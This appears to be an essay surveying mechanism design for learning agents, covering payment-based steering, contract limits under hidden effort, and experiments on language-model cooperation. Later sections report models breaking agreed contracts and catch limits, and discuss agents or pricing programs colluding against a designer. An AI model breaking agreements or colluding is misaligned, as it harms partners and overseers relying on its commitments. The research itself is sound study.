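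A designer can sometimes write fixed rules that guarantee learners will reach equilibrium, depending on the game. Suppose the two Cournot firms described earlier both start at 10 units and then keep choosing the best response to each other's last quantity. They produce 25, then 17.5, then 21.25, halving their distance from the equilibrium of 20 each time. With a third firm, the equilibrium is 15 units each, but the same process never gets there. If all three start at 10, they alternate between 20 and 10 forever.

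Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*, construct rules for sharing a resource or choosing the level of a public good under which the distance always shrinks. The only equilibrium gives the allocation with the highest total value to the participants. Their guarantee covers only agents that best-respond to past play, whether they use the last round, the last several rounds or the whole history. The designer also has to know limits on how fast each participant's marginal value falls.

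### Steering no-regret learners

Most games have neither of these structures, and learners can get stuck at a bad equilibrium when a better one exists. Suppose two agents can use an old protocol or a new one. An agent that keeps the old protocol gets 0.5 whatever the other does. If both adopt the new one, each gets 0.6, but an agent that adopts it alone gets nothing. Both using the old protocol is an equilibrium, and so is both using the new one. Learners that start mostly using the old protocol will tend to stay with it.

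*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) introduces a mediator that pays agents to move towards an equilibrium it has chosen. In the basic version, no agent randomises in this target equilibrium, and the mediator knows the game, whose payoffs all lie between 0 and 1. It also knows a bound on each agent's regret, which is calculated with the payments included. It cannot fine agents. Steering succeeds if, as the number of rounds grows, play approaches the target and the average payment per round approaches zero.

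For games in which everyone moves at once, the payment rule is simple:

- An agent that doesn't play its part in the target gets nothing.
- If everyone plays their part, each agent gets a small bonus, α.
- If an agent plays its part and somebody else doesn't, that agent gets 1 + α.

With α = 0.1, an agent that adopts the new protocol gets 0.7 if the other agent does too and 1.1 if it doesn't. Keeping the old protocol still earns 0.5. In general, the target action beats every alternative by at least α, whatever the others do. When the others comply, the target action was already a best response, and the bonus breaks any tie. When they don't, the extra payment of 1 covers the most an agent could lose by complying.

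The large payments become rare because agents learn to comply. Suppose each agent's total regret over T rounds is at most √T. Each time an agent strays, its regret grows by at least α, so it can stray in at most √T/α rounds. With α = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, or a tenth. Each agent's average payment per round is then at most 0.1 for the bonus plus 0.1 for the rounds in which the other agent strayed.

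If the mediator plans for more rounds, it can set a smaller α. The best α shrinks as T^(−1/4), and so do the limits on straying and on average payments. Over 100 million rounds, α can be 0.01, which limits the average payment to 0.02. The limit on total payments still rises, from 2,000 to 2 million per agent. Cutting the limit on the average payment tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

A fixed total budget would not be enough to steer every no-regret learner. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show this with two agents that can coordinate on A or B and a mediator that wants B and can spend at most M. For the first M² rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with payments, which causes no regret. After that, they play A whenever neither would gain by switching, given the payments on offer. Otherwise they choose actions that make the mediator pay more than ½, which can happen fewer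 than 2M times before the budget runs out. By then their permitted regret, 2√T after T rounds, is large enough to cover these rounds, so they play A in all but finitely many rounds. Ordinary learning programs needn't behave this way, but a guarantee for every no-regret learner has to cover agents that do.

The target also has to be an equilibrium already. Payments can cheaply move agents from one equilibrium to a better one, but keeping them at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium requires continuing payments. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two software agents, an agent whose partner works gains 2 by shirking, so the mediator would have to keep paying each of them at least 2 per round to sustain mutual work. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) describes other games in which the average payment must stay constant.

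Steering agents to some equilibria takes advice as well as payments. Suppose two agents each gain 1 by choosing the same action and lose 1 otherwise, and an outsider loses 10 whenever they match. The best equilibrium for the three combined is for both agents to choose at random, so that they match only half the time. Vanishing payments alone can't keep the agents there, but a mediator that can also send private recommendations can flip a separate coin for each agent, recommend the action it selects, and steer both agents to follow the recommendations.

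### What the mediator has to see and know

When all agents move once and at the same time, the mediator only needs to see their actions. In a game with several moves, it may see the moves agents made but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that when the mediator sees only the moves made, no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game.

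The counterexample is a game in which cooperation benefits an agent only if everyone cooperates. The mediator could reward agents for cooperating in situations that come up often, but those situations would also occur in the good equilibrium, so the payments would never stop. The mediator could instead reward an agent for cooperating just before another agent defects. That would cost nothing once everyone cooperated, but with many agents the situation is so rare that the reward has to be enormous.

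Steering becomes possible again if the largest payment can grow with the number of rounds, T. Average payments then shrink like T^(−1/8), so cutting them tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. These are worst-case rates, and steering looks easier in practice. In experiments on small benchmark games, a payment cap of 8 or less was usually enough to bring regret-minimising programs to the exact target in finitely many rounds.

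The mediator may not know the agents' payoffs either. Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it may not reveal them, because a no-regret learner may respond late. If it has done better so far than any fixed action would have, it can play anything for a while without breaking its guarantee. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has the mediator work against the agent, shifting payments between actions to keep its total reward low. If the agent privately gets 0.6 more from A than from B, the two sides balance when the mediator pays 0.6 more for B on average, which reveals the difference. With several agents, the mediator uses signals to study one at a time.

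Once the designer has learned the payoffs, it can steer agents towards the outcome worth most to it after payments. It may keep paying forever if the outcome justifies the cost, so this method also covers cases like the prisoner's dilemma. But in the worst case, even the best possible method needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of combinations of actions, which is 59,049 for ten agents with three actions each.

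Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, answer a question the original steering work left open. Their mediator sees only how each round played out, doesn't know the agents' payoffs, and has to find the best equilibrium while steering towards it. Average payments over T rounds still shrink like T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. For very large populations with unknown rewards, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. The average amount paid above a baseline that keeps the target stable shrinks to zero, but the baseline itself may be expensive.

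### Mechanisms that learn while agents respond

When a designer learns from agents' reports, a badly chosen payment can give agents a reason to lie, and their lies then distort the next payment. A seller in a second-price auction can experiment with the minimum price without causing this problem, because honest bidding remains optimal.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a principal that pays N agents to label images. Looking at an image takes effort, and the principal normally never learns the true label, so it can reward an agent only by comparing reports. It also doesn't know in advance how the agents' observations are related. The mechanism therefore keeps a set of possible relationships that fit the reports so far, and looks for the lowest payments that make honest work worthwhile under all of them. As reports accumulate,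 the set shrinks and the payments fall.

With high probability, honesty remains each agent's best choice throughout. Compared with a principal that knew everything from the start, the total overpayment grows like N√T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average overpayment approaches zero. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive mechanism can do better in the worst case. But the honesty guarantee assumes that the other agents are honest and that each agent cares only about its payment in the current round. An agent that looked further ahead might lie to keep the principal uncertain and the payments high.

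Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, adjust a mechanism based on how agents play. They test whether the observed strategies could maximise the agents' total payoff for some set of preferences, measure how far the strategies are from passing this test, and change the rules to reduce the gap. Agents must reach a Nash equilibrium under each version of the rules before the designer evaluates it, so they have to finish learning between adjustments.

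Other researchers train the designer by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) trained a tax planner for a simulated economy of traders. Their method evaluates a policy by searching for the worst outcome that taxpayers might plausibly settle on, so the planner can't rely on a favourable equilibrium. The resulting policy raised the taxpayers' welfare by up to 15%, even with taxpayers unlike those in training.

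The method allows for taxpayers whose preferences the planner has slightly misjudged, or who make small mistakes. It is less informative about taxpayers who plan ahead. The margin of error Zhao and colleagues need for them is at least as large as the biggest payoff an agent can get, and it grows with the agent's patience, so the planner has to prepare for almost any behaviour.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, have the planner build a model of the agents from their past behaviour and practise on it. In simulations of taxation, team coordination and choosing where to put a facility, this method gave better results than standard reinforcement learning and needed less interaction with the agents themselves. The model infers hidden traits, such as skill, but treats them as fixed. That assumption would not hold for an agent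 that works out how the planner reacts and changes its response to taxes as a result.

These approaches differ mainly in what they require of the agents and the designer:

| Approach | Agents | Designer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sandholm | Many small users who drift to better routes | Travel times at each traffic level, and current traffic |
| Sinha and Anastasopoulos | Best-respond to past play | Limits on how marginal values change |
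| Zhang, Farina and colleagues | No regret | The payoffs and a bound on regret |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | No regret after each signal | The available actions, but not the payoffs |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | No regret within each context | The structure of the game, but not the payoffs |
| Han and colleagues | Maximise the expected payment this round | No prior knowledge of agents' beliefs |
| Snow and Krishnamurthy | Already at a Nash equilibrium | Observed strategies, but not the payoffs |
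| Zhao and colleagues | Close to no regret | Rough estimates of the payoffs |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Fixed responses that depend on hidden traits | Past behaviour only |

### When agents look ahead or act together

The no-regret condition describes an agent's results, so the designer doesn't need to know the agent's learning algorithm. *Incentive Design in the Machine Learning Age* (Lin, 2025) shows that a designer facing a single agent can treat any no-regret learner as approximately best-responding. But language models and Q-learning agents that remember their rivals' moves may not satisfy the condition. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that agents learn separately in each context, but a language model may carry lessons from one context to another.

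Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study how to steer agents whose learning rules are unknown. Payments depend on the whole history, so the designer can infer how agents learn from their past reactions. The paper identifies conditions under which a successful steering strategy exists. The designer must still start with a class of possible learning rules.

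Agents large enough to influence the payments cause a different problem. Sandholm's drivers are each too small to affect the tolls, but suppose one company routes all thousand cars. Without tolls, it would choose the efficient split of 400 and 600 because it bears all the delays. The tolls charge it for those delays a second time, so it would send only 300 cars down the narrow road, and average travel time would rise from 32 to 32.5 minutes.

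The steering payments can reward agents for failing to settle. In the protocol example, two agents that both comply each get 0.7 per round. If they took turns keeping the old protocol, the one that kept it would get 0.5 and the other 1.1, so each would average 0.8. The mediator would pay 1.1 per round instead of 0.2 for as long as they alternated.

No-regret learners can't do this indefinitely. An agent gives up 0.2 whenever it takes its turn with the old protocol, so over 10,000 rounds its regret reaches 1,000, well above the bound of 100. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even if one central algorithm chooses the agents' actions, as long as each agent still has no regret. But the two agents earn more with regret than without it, so owners who understood the payments would have a reason to choose a different kind of learner.

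A mediator that knows the payoffs can prevent this particular scheme by paying less. An agent that adopts the new protocol alone needs only a little more than 0.5 to prefer it. If the mediator pays 0.6 instead of 1.1, agents that take turns earn an average of 0.55, which is less than they would earn by complying.

This fix works because the agents prefer the target to the old outcome. Two colluding Cournot firms, by contrast, each earn 50 more per round than at the equilibrium. If they look ahead and can sustain the collusion, a regulator that can pay but not fine must offer each firm at least that much per round to stop. The payments would never shrink to zero, though they could still be worthwhile because buyers gain 350 per round from the lower price.

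## The case that rules leave a welfare gap they cannot close

Every payment described so far depends on something the designer can see, such as a bid, the number of cars on a road or the protocol an agent adopts. Huang and colleagues study cases where the rules can't cover something that affects the outcome. They argue that selfish agents then achieve less than the best possible total welfare under any rules the designer can realistically write, even if the agents always settle on the best equilibrium those rules allow.

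### Effort that nobody can verify

Suppose two firms' agents build software together, and each delivers its half of the code. A court can check that the code arrived, but not whether an agent tested it thoroughly (high effort) or hardly at all (low effort). The table shows what an agent earns.

| | Partner's effort is high | Partner's effort is low |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 4 | 1 |
| Low effort | 5 | 2 |

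An agent earns 1 more from low effort whatever its partner does, so both agents choose it and get 2 each, for a total of 4 out of a possible 8.

In the earlier shirking example, the designer could fine a shirker. Here payments can depend only on delivery, and both agents deliver regardless of effort. A bonus of 10 for delivery raises the payoffs of 4 and 5 to 14 and 15, and those of 1 and 2 to 11 and 12, so low effort still earns 1 more. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because an agent receives it whether its effort is high or low.

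In Huang and colleagues' version, agents can also openly refuse to contribute. A contract is worth having because it can prevent such refusals, but agents can still do the agreed work badly.

### Defining the gap

Huang and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, each with a probability. The rules sort these states into cells and cannot distinguish between states in the same cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. Suppose customers will need either fast software or secure software, and the agents will learn which but a court will not. Whichever kind a clause demands, it will be wrong in one of the two states.

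The cooperation gap measures the resulting loss. Let W\*(ω) be the highest total payoff that the agents could reach in state ω, and let W̄(M, ω) be the total in the best Nash equilibrium of selfish agents under mechanism M. The gap is the average difference between them:

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)].

These totals count only the participating agents, so outsiders can be harmed even when the gap is zero. In the hidden-effort example, the gap is 4. If there were four equally likely states with the same payoffs, and effort were observable in three of them so that the rules could secure it there, the gap would be 1.

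The main result needs a condition that Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility (Property 5 in their paper). A mechanism has this property if there are states, with a positive total probability, in which no efficient combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Theorem 6 holds that if every available mechanism has the property, then Δ(M) is above zero for all of them. Corollary 7 adds that one minimum loss, η, applies to every such mechanism:

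η = (probability of the least likely state) × (smallest loss from any inefficient combination of actions).

In the four-state example, the least likely state has probability 1/4 and the smallest loss is 2, which occurs when only one agent slacks. The corollary therefore guarantees a gap of at least 0.5, which is half the actual gap.

A positive welfare gap doesn't mean cooperation collapses. Ng and Shen cite the theorem when introducing their market simulation, but they count a mechanism as robust if honest agents' utility stays positive. A market can meet that standard and still fall well short of the best total utility.

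### How concern for the group closes it

Now suppose that each agent cares about the group's total payoff, W, as well as its own payoff, u. Huang and colleagues write its goal as

V = u + λW,

where λ is zero for a selfish agent. If the partner's effort is high, an agent in the example values high effort at 4 + 8λ and low effort at 5 + 6λ. If the partner's effort is low, the values are 1 + 6λ and 2 + 4λ. Either way, high effort costs the agent 1 and raises the group's total by 2. It becomes the dominant strategy once λ exceeds one half.

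In general, λ must exceed the agent's private gain from deviating divided by the group's loss. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some finite λ makes the efficient combination an equilibrium in every state. The agents have to know which actions are best, which requires information the rules lack. They also prove that raising λ never destabilises an equilibrium that was already efficient. Where defection is dominant, agents that all cooperate each do better than selfish agents would (4 instead of 2 in this example). The guarantees assume that all agents have the same λ. In the example, a caring agent with a selfish partner would get 1.

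Agents that care about the group can still fail to coordinate. In the earlier protocol example, an agent that adopts the new protocol alone lowers the total from 1 to 0.5, so even agents that care only about the total could stay with the old one. This game isn't a social dilemma under Huang and colleagues' definition, which requires cooperation to raise the total whatever the others do.

In workshop slides, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including Huang, make the complementary argument that groups of agents need well-designed institutions as well as aligned individuals.

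### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof of Theorem 6 is short and valid, but nearly all of its content is in Property 5, which assumes that in some states no efficient combination is an equilibrium. Every equilibrium in those states must then have a lower total than the best possible total. In all other states the difference is at least zero, so the average difference is positive.

The proof doesn't use the definition of an incontractible cell. The hidden-effort example can have a single state, in which high effort by both agents is best. Its cell is therefore not incontractible, yet the gap is 4. Conversely, if the agents choosing between fast and secure software each received half of the sales revenue, they would build whatever customers needed without any rule. The gap would then be zero even though the cell is incontractible. The theorem matters in practice only if real mechanisms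 have Property 5.

Huang and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for this in an appendix. One is that the record available to the designer is exactly the same whether an agent does its part or defects. Any payment based on that record is then also the same, so it leaves the agent's original incentive to defect unchanged, as happened with the bonus for delivery.

The other condition concerns the size of payments. Even if the designer can verify a defection, the largest possible penalty may be smaller than the gain from defecting. If effort were visible in the example but fines were capped at 0.5, an agent would still be better off slacking, because slacking gains it 1.

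Huang and colleagues also list reasons why real contracts leave things out. Parties may be unable to prove a fact in court, or may find a clause too costly to write or enforce. Some situations may be too complex for any finite description, and parties sometimes keep terms vague on purpose. These reasons are plausible, but they prove only that unverifiable defections and limited payments lead to Property 5, and leave a fuller classification to future work.

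Huang and colleagues need to qualify their claim because of their concession about complete contracts and unlimited payments. In their May 2026 preprint, they wrote that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, but in the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, they wrote that no "common" mechanism can. The second wording is safer because the proof can't establish which mechanisms are realistic.

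The evidence condition is hard to meet because most work leaves some trace. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold miner whose employer can't observe effort. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. With a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the employer expects a profit of 1,000. With a bonus of 100 for finding gold, working hard raises the miner's average pay by 33, which is enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the employer's expected profit rises to about 1,433.

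The same approach could work for the software agents. Suppose an agent's code fails within a month 10% of the time if the agent tested it carefully and 30% of the time if it didn't. A penalty F for failure then costs a careless agent 0.2F more on average. If careful testing costs the agent 1, a penalty above 5 makes it worthwhile. If careless testing raised the failure rate only to 12%, the penalty would have to exceed 50. The weaker the evidence of carelessness, the larger the penalty must be, so whether a gap remains depends on how much an agent or its owner can be made to pay.

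Rauba and colleagues argue that hidden effort and information are normal in systems of language models. A supervising model doesn't see everything in another agent's context window (the text the agent can draw on), can't interpret its weights, and usually doesn't see its reasoning. They accept that the supervisor could in principle read reasoning written as text. A company that runs all the agents can also log what each one reads and writes. The argument that effort can't be verified seems stronger when the agents belong to different firms that won't share their logs.

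### Teams that share what they produce

Economists found that a version of the problem arises under a much weaker assumption about evidence. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström studied a team whose total output everyone can verify, but not who contributed what. He showed that the team can't secure efficient effort if it always divides exactly what it produces among its members.

In the software example, suppose a court can verify whether the agents' total payoff is 8, 6 or 4, and can order payments between them. If the total is 6, the court knows that one agent slacked, but not which one. To deter the first agent, it must make that agent at least 1 worse off when the total is 6. To deter the second, it must do the same to that agent. The two penalties add up to at least 2, but payments between the agents always add up to zero, so the court cannot deter both.

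Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the general proof. At the efficient level of effort, the last bit of effort costs an agent about as much as it adds to output. An agent that reduces output by a small amount ε therefore saves about ε in effort, so its pay must fall by about ε to deter it. Because nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much. For a team of n, the cuts total about nε, but the team has only ε less to share. This contradiction holds for any team of two or more. Border also explains that a simpler proof using calculus would be incomplete because a team could use a sharing rule with sudden jumps.

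Holmström's result is stronger evidence than Theorem 6 that rules have limits. Huang and colleagues assume that no efficient combination of efforts is an equilibrium, while Holmström derives this from an ordinary restriction on payments.

The remedy is to lift this restriction and let money leave the team. In the example, the court could fine each agent 1.5 if the total is 6 and 3 if it is 4. An agent with a hard-working partner would then get 4 for high effort and 3.5 for low effort. With a slacking partner, it would get −0.5 for high effort and −1 for low effort. High effort is then dominant, so nobody pays a fine in equilibrium. Holmström argued that a principal, such as a firm's owner, is useful partly because it can run such schemes.

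But an owner who keeps the fines may want the team to fail. If one agent slacks, the owner collects 3, while the slacker earns only 0.5 less than by working hard. The owner could secretly pay that agent 1 to slack. The owner and the slacker would both be better off, and the other agent would be left with −0.5. The scheme therefore needs an owner who won't make such deals, or a rule that sends the fines elsewhere.

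*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes repeated play as another known solution. Team members who expect to keep working together can promise each other bonuses and keep those promises to preserve future cooperation. A team can also use better evidence, such as a ranking of the partners' efforts. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a sharing rule for contracts that can depend on such a ranking, even an imprecise one. The rule secures efficient effort and always pays out the whole output to the team. Holmström had already shown that competition between agents helps only by revealing information.

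### Contracts about a future nobody can describe

Huang and colleagues also draw on an older dispute about whether it matters that people can't describe the future in a contract. Economists who studied incomplete contracts usually assumed that it did. If a buyer and a developer can't say today which feature the buyer will need next year, they apparently can't agree today on its delivery.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that the parties to a contract only need to forecast their possible payoffs and the probabilities of those payoffs. Suppose they know that one feature will be worth 10 to the buyer and cost 4 to build, and that the rest will be worthless. They can leave the feature unnamed and agree on a procedure for naming it once they know which one it is. The procedure can use staged payments, like those in Moore and Repullo's mechanisms,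 to make honest answers worthwhile. The parties then do as well as if they had described every possibility at the start. Economists call this the irrelevance theorem.

The theorem requires that each party can forecast payoffs and that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. It also has technical requirements about preferences and about what the eventual state reveals about earlier hidden actions. Maskin and Tirole believed that most existing models of incomplete contracts met these technical requirements, but they gave examples that didn't. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) stressed that the parties may still do worse than they would with a fully contingent contract, because contracts can be incomplete for other reasons.

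Hidden effort is one of those other reasons. The agents can describe "thorough testing" but have difficulty proving that it happened. Asking them what they know is still useful, because an agent that worked hard and received 1 instead of 4 knows that its partner slacked, even if no court does. The contract could therefore require each agent to report on the other after the work is done, and impose a fine of 2 on any agent whose partner reports low effort.

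If an agent's own pay doesn't depend on its report, it loses nothing by being honest. An agent that slacks then gets 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 4, so working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium for both agents. The cooperation gap is zero because Huang and colleagues measure it at the best equilibrium. The evidence condition no longer applies because slacking changes the partner's report, and therefore the record. But slacking and reporting high effort is also an equilibrium for both agents, so this contract doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

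The main objection to Maskin and Tirole is that the parties can renegotiate. Mechanisms that make people reveal what they know often rely on the threat of a wasteful outcome, such as a fine on both parties. If someone triggers the threat, both parties would rather cancel the contract and share the money they save. If they expect to do that, the threat does not deter them.

Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, showed how serious this can be with a model of a buyer and seller who can't commit not to renegotiate, and for whom only one of n possible future trades will turn out to be efficient. As n grows, the outcome under any long-term contract based on the parties' messages approaches the outcome they would get if they could agree on a trade only after learning which one was efficient. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*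 (1999) with a model they presented as a rigorous foundation for the idea that contracts are incomplete.

Part of the disagreement is about how rational the parties are. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, pointed to a tension between assuming that people are rational and that they face transaction costs. In many models, the parties can calculate exactly how much they will lose from a badly written contract but can't write a better one.

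It is unclear which side of the dispute fits AI agents better. Two firms could run a contract as a program that neither can change, which would make a promise not to renegotiate more credible than it usually is between people. But if the firms control the program together, they can agree to replace it. Huang and colleagues side with the critics of Maskin and Tirole, and their experiments let agents rewrite contracts every month. I would give the result little weight, because the agents usually failed to rewrite even contracts that were clearly bad for them.

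### Testing the gap on language models

Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Each game gave two copies of a model a realistic scenario with a table of payoffs. In one scenario, two companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against criminals who misuse their AI models. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and others were stag hunts, in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperative partner but risky if the partner defects.

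The simple version had two actions, cooperate and defect. The hidden-effort version had four, because each agent also chose high or low effort. In some games, the agents first negotiated a contract for up to five turns. For contracts that would be enforced, another model translated the contract into a program that could fine agents, transfer points between them or replace an agent's action. The program could detect whether an agent had cooperated but not how much effort it had made.

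The researchers told some models to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. A third set received neither instruction. The table shows how often each set reached the highest possible total in the four-action prisoner's dilemma, averaged over the five models.

| | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to help the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
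| Unenforced contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |

Huang and colleagues report a cooperation gap of 60 percentage points for selfish agents with enforced contracts. In the two-action version, where the contract could cover everything, the gap was 16 points and not statistically significant. The stag hunts gave similar results, with gaps of 68 and 16 points. These differences support the claim that hidden effort limits what contracts can do.

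But the 60 points measure how often agents missed the exact optimum, while the gap in the theorem measures how much welfare they lost. The difference is large in these games. Huang and colleagues built the four-action payoffs from the two-action ones with a formula. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 12 to each agent in the original game and mutual defection is worth 0. Once a contract has secured cooperation, the formula gives each agent the following payoffs:

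| | Partner's effort is high | Partner's effort is low |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 10 | 7 |
| Low effort | 12 | 6 |

High effort by both agents gives the best total, 20, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 2 by slacking. The theorem therefore applies. Unlike in the earlier example, an agent whose partner slacks does better by working hard, so one agent working hard while the other slacks is an equilibrium, with a total of 19. The cooperation gap is only 1, compared with a loss of 24 in the equilibrium without a contract. An enforced contract can in principle remove 23 of those 24 points.

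Two copies of one model have no obvious way to decide which of them should slack. If both randomise in the same way, each works hard a third of the time in equilibrium. They then reach the exact optimum in only one game in nine and average a total of 16 across all games. Much of the measured shortfall could therefore come from failing to coordinate on the best equilibrium.

Actual payoffs give a better idea of the loss. With enforced contracts, selfish agents earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% in the stag hunt. Some of the loss in the prisoner's dilemma arose because contracts didn't always secure the visible action. Agents cooperated in 82% of those games, compared with 98% in the stag hunt. GPT-4o wrote less effective contracts than the other models and, when told to be selfish, reached the optimum in under 1% of prisoner's dilemmas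 with enforced contracts.

The prosocial results are also less surprising because Huang and colleagues made the agents prosocial by changing their instructions. In a related fishing experiment, the prompt told an agent that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its own reward would be 50. A model with that goal has no dilemma to solve. Its success shows that language models can follow such an instruction and work out what it requires, but not that developers could reliably train the same concern into them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a prompt and suggest changing a model's weights or internal representations instead.

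### A shared lake

The fishing experiment consisted of 900 longer runs, in which five agents shared a lake for up to 12 months. The lake could hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever was left at the end of a month doubled, up to that limit. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the lake would recover fully every time and the group would catch 600 tons in a year. In half the runs, the growth factor was instead random, either 1.5 or 2.5, so the agents could not write the ideal catch into a contract in advance.

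Averaged over all the contract settings, increasing the number of prosocial agents from none to five raised the group's catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 tons when growth was predictable and made no clear difference when growth was random.

Enforced contracts did badly when growth was predictable because the agents wrote poor ones. The theorem can't explain this failure, since a limit of 10 tons per agent would have been easy to write and enforce. Many contracts set limits far below what the lake could sustain. In one case, GPT-4o agents allowed themselves 1.5 tons each until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When a contract was provably inefficient, agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. Better contract writing could fix this without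 making the agents less selfish.

Selfish agents also tried to exceed the agreed limit in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts and in 38.7% under unenforced ones. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that enforcement reduces the intention to defect without removing it. That is plausible, but under enforcement an agent often had little to lose by asking for too much, because the program would reduce its catch to the limit.

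A smaller test separated the effect of enforcement from that of the contract's wording. The researchers gave Grok 4.1 Fast fixed contracts and varied only whether they told it that the contract would be enforced. In the one-shot games, it broke the contract 4% of the time when it was told this and 27% of the time when it wasn't. In the fishing game, the rates were 51% and 85%. The fishing contract limited each agent to only 3 tons, so an agent could gain a lot by ignoring it.

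### How much models care without being told to

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ for each model from the two-action games, with no contract and no instruction to be selfish or prosocial. They assumed that a model usually picks the action with the higher V but sometimes makes mistakes, then found the λ and mistake rate that best fit the model's choices across 30 scenarios.

GPT-4o had an estimated λ of at least 4.1, though a very high λ with many mistakes fits the data about as well as a lower λ with fewer. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three models. For one of those three, GPT-5.4 Mini, a negative λ would have fitted even better, as if the model slightly preferred a lower total for the group. Huang and colleagues conclude that most current models won't close the cooperation gap unless developers make them prosocial.

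Their own results make this doubtful. In the four-action payoffs above, an agent with a hard-working partner gains 2 by slacking and lowers the group's payoff by 1, so it needs a λ above 2 to keep working hard. The four models with a λ near zero should therefore have slacked. Yet with an enforced contract and neither instruction, they reached the optimum in 80% to 96% of games. The selfish behaviour behind the 60-point gap came from models that the researchers had told to be selfish.

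The agreement may have changed how the models saw the situation. The models did about as well with unenforced contracts, so the threat of enforcement can't be the main reason. In one sample prompt that included an agreement, the researchers told the model to honour its commitment. The agreement covered only safeguards and the sharing of benefits, but a model could easily read the instruction as a request to do the job properly. The scenarios may also have mattered, since high effort often meant taking more care over safety.

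A λ estimated without a contract therefore poorly predicts what a model will do after making an agreement. This weakens the case for adding explicit prosocial goals to these models, but it doesn't show that incentives were enough. An agent whose partner worked hard could still earn more by slacking, which the contract couldn't detect, so something other than the payoffs kept most of these agents working.

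## The case that learning, not the rules, selects the outcome

Huang and colleagues measure the cooperation gap at the best equilibrium the rules allow, but not whether agents reach it. When agents meet repeatedly, most rules allow many equilibria, and how the agents learn determines which one they reach, if any. Some researchers therefore want to correct the learning, for instance by auditing pricing programs for signs that they aren't competing.

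### What repetition does to a one-round guarantee

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a single second-price auction. Suppose a seller auctions one item every day to two bidders, A and B, who each value it at 10. If both bid honestly, the price is 10 and neither gains anything. Now suppose B bids zero on any day after A has bid zero. By bidding zero today, A gives up nothing and can win tomorrow's item for free. Honest bidding is still best against any fixed list of bids, but here B's bids depend on A's.

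The folk theorem applies to any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is what one unit of next round's profit is worth now.

In the Cournot example, suppose each firm produces 15 units as long as both have always done so, and otherwise produces 20 forever. A firm that sticks to this earns 450 per round. A firm that deviates earns 506.25 once and 400 in every later round. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium if

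450/(1 − δ) ≥ 506.25 + 400δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 56.25/106.25, or about 0.53. The threat is credible because 20 units each is the one-round equilibrium, so neither firm would gain by failing to carry it out.

Real firms easily pass this threshold. A firm that sets its output daily and discounts profits by 5% a year has a δ of about 0.9999. Slow detection makes collusion only slightly harder. If each firm needs ten rounds to notice a deviation, δ has to be at least 0.94.

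The theorem allows the firms to collude but doesn't predict that they will. Producing 20 units each forever is also an equilibrium at every δ, as are many patterns in between, and learning programs could in principle find any of them. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs that could see past prices learned to punish price cuts. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for such systems of reward and punishment, and treat other cases of high prices as a failure to optimise. That suggests an obvious remedy, banning programs that make threats.

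### Collusion by estimation error

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that programs with no memory of past moves, and therefore no way to retaliate, can still end up colluding. They call the cause spontaneous coupling.

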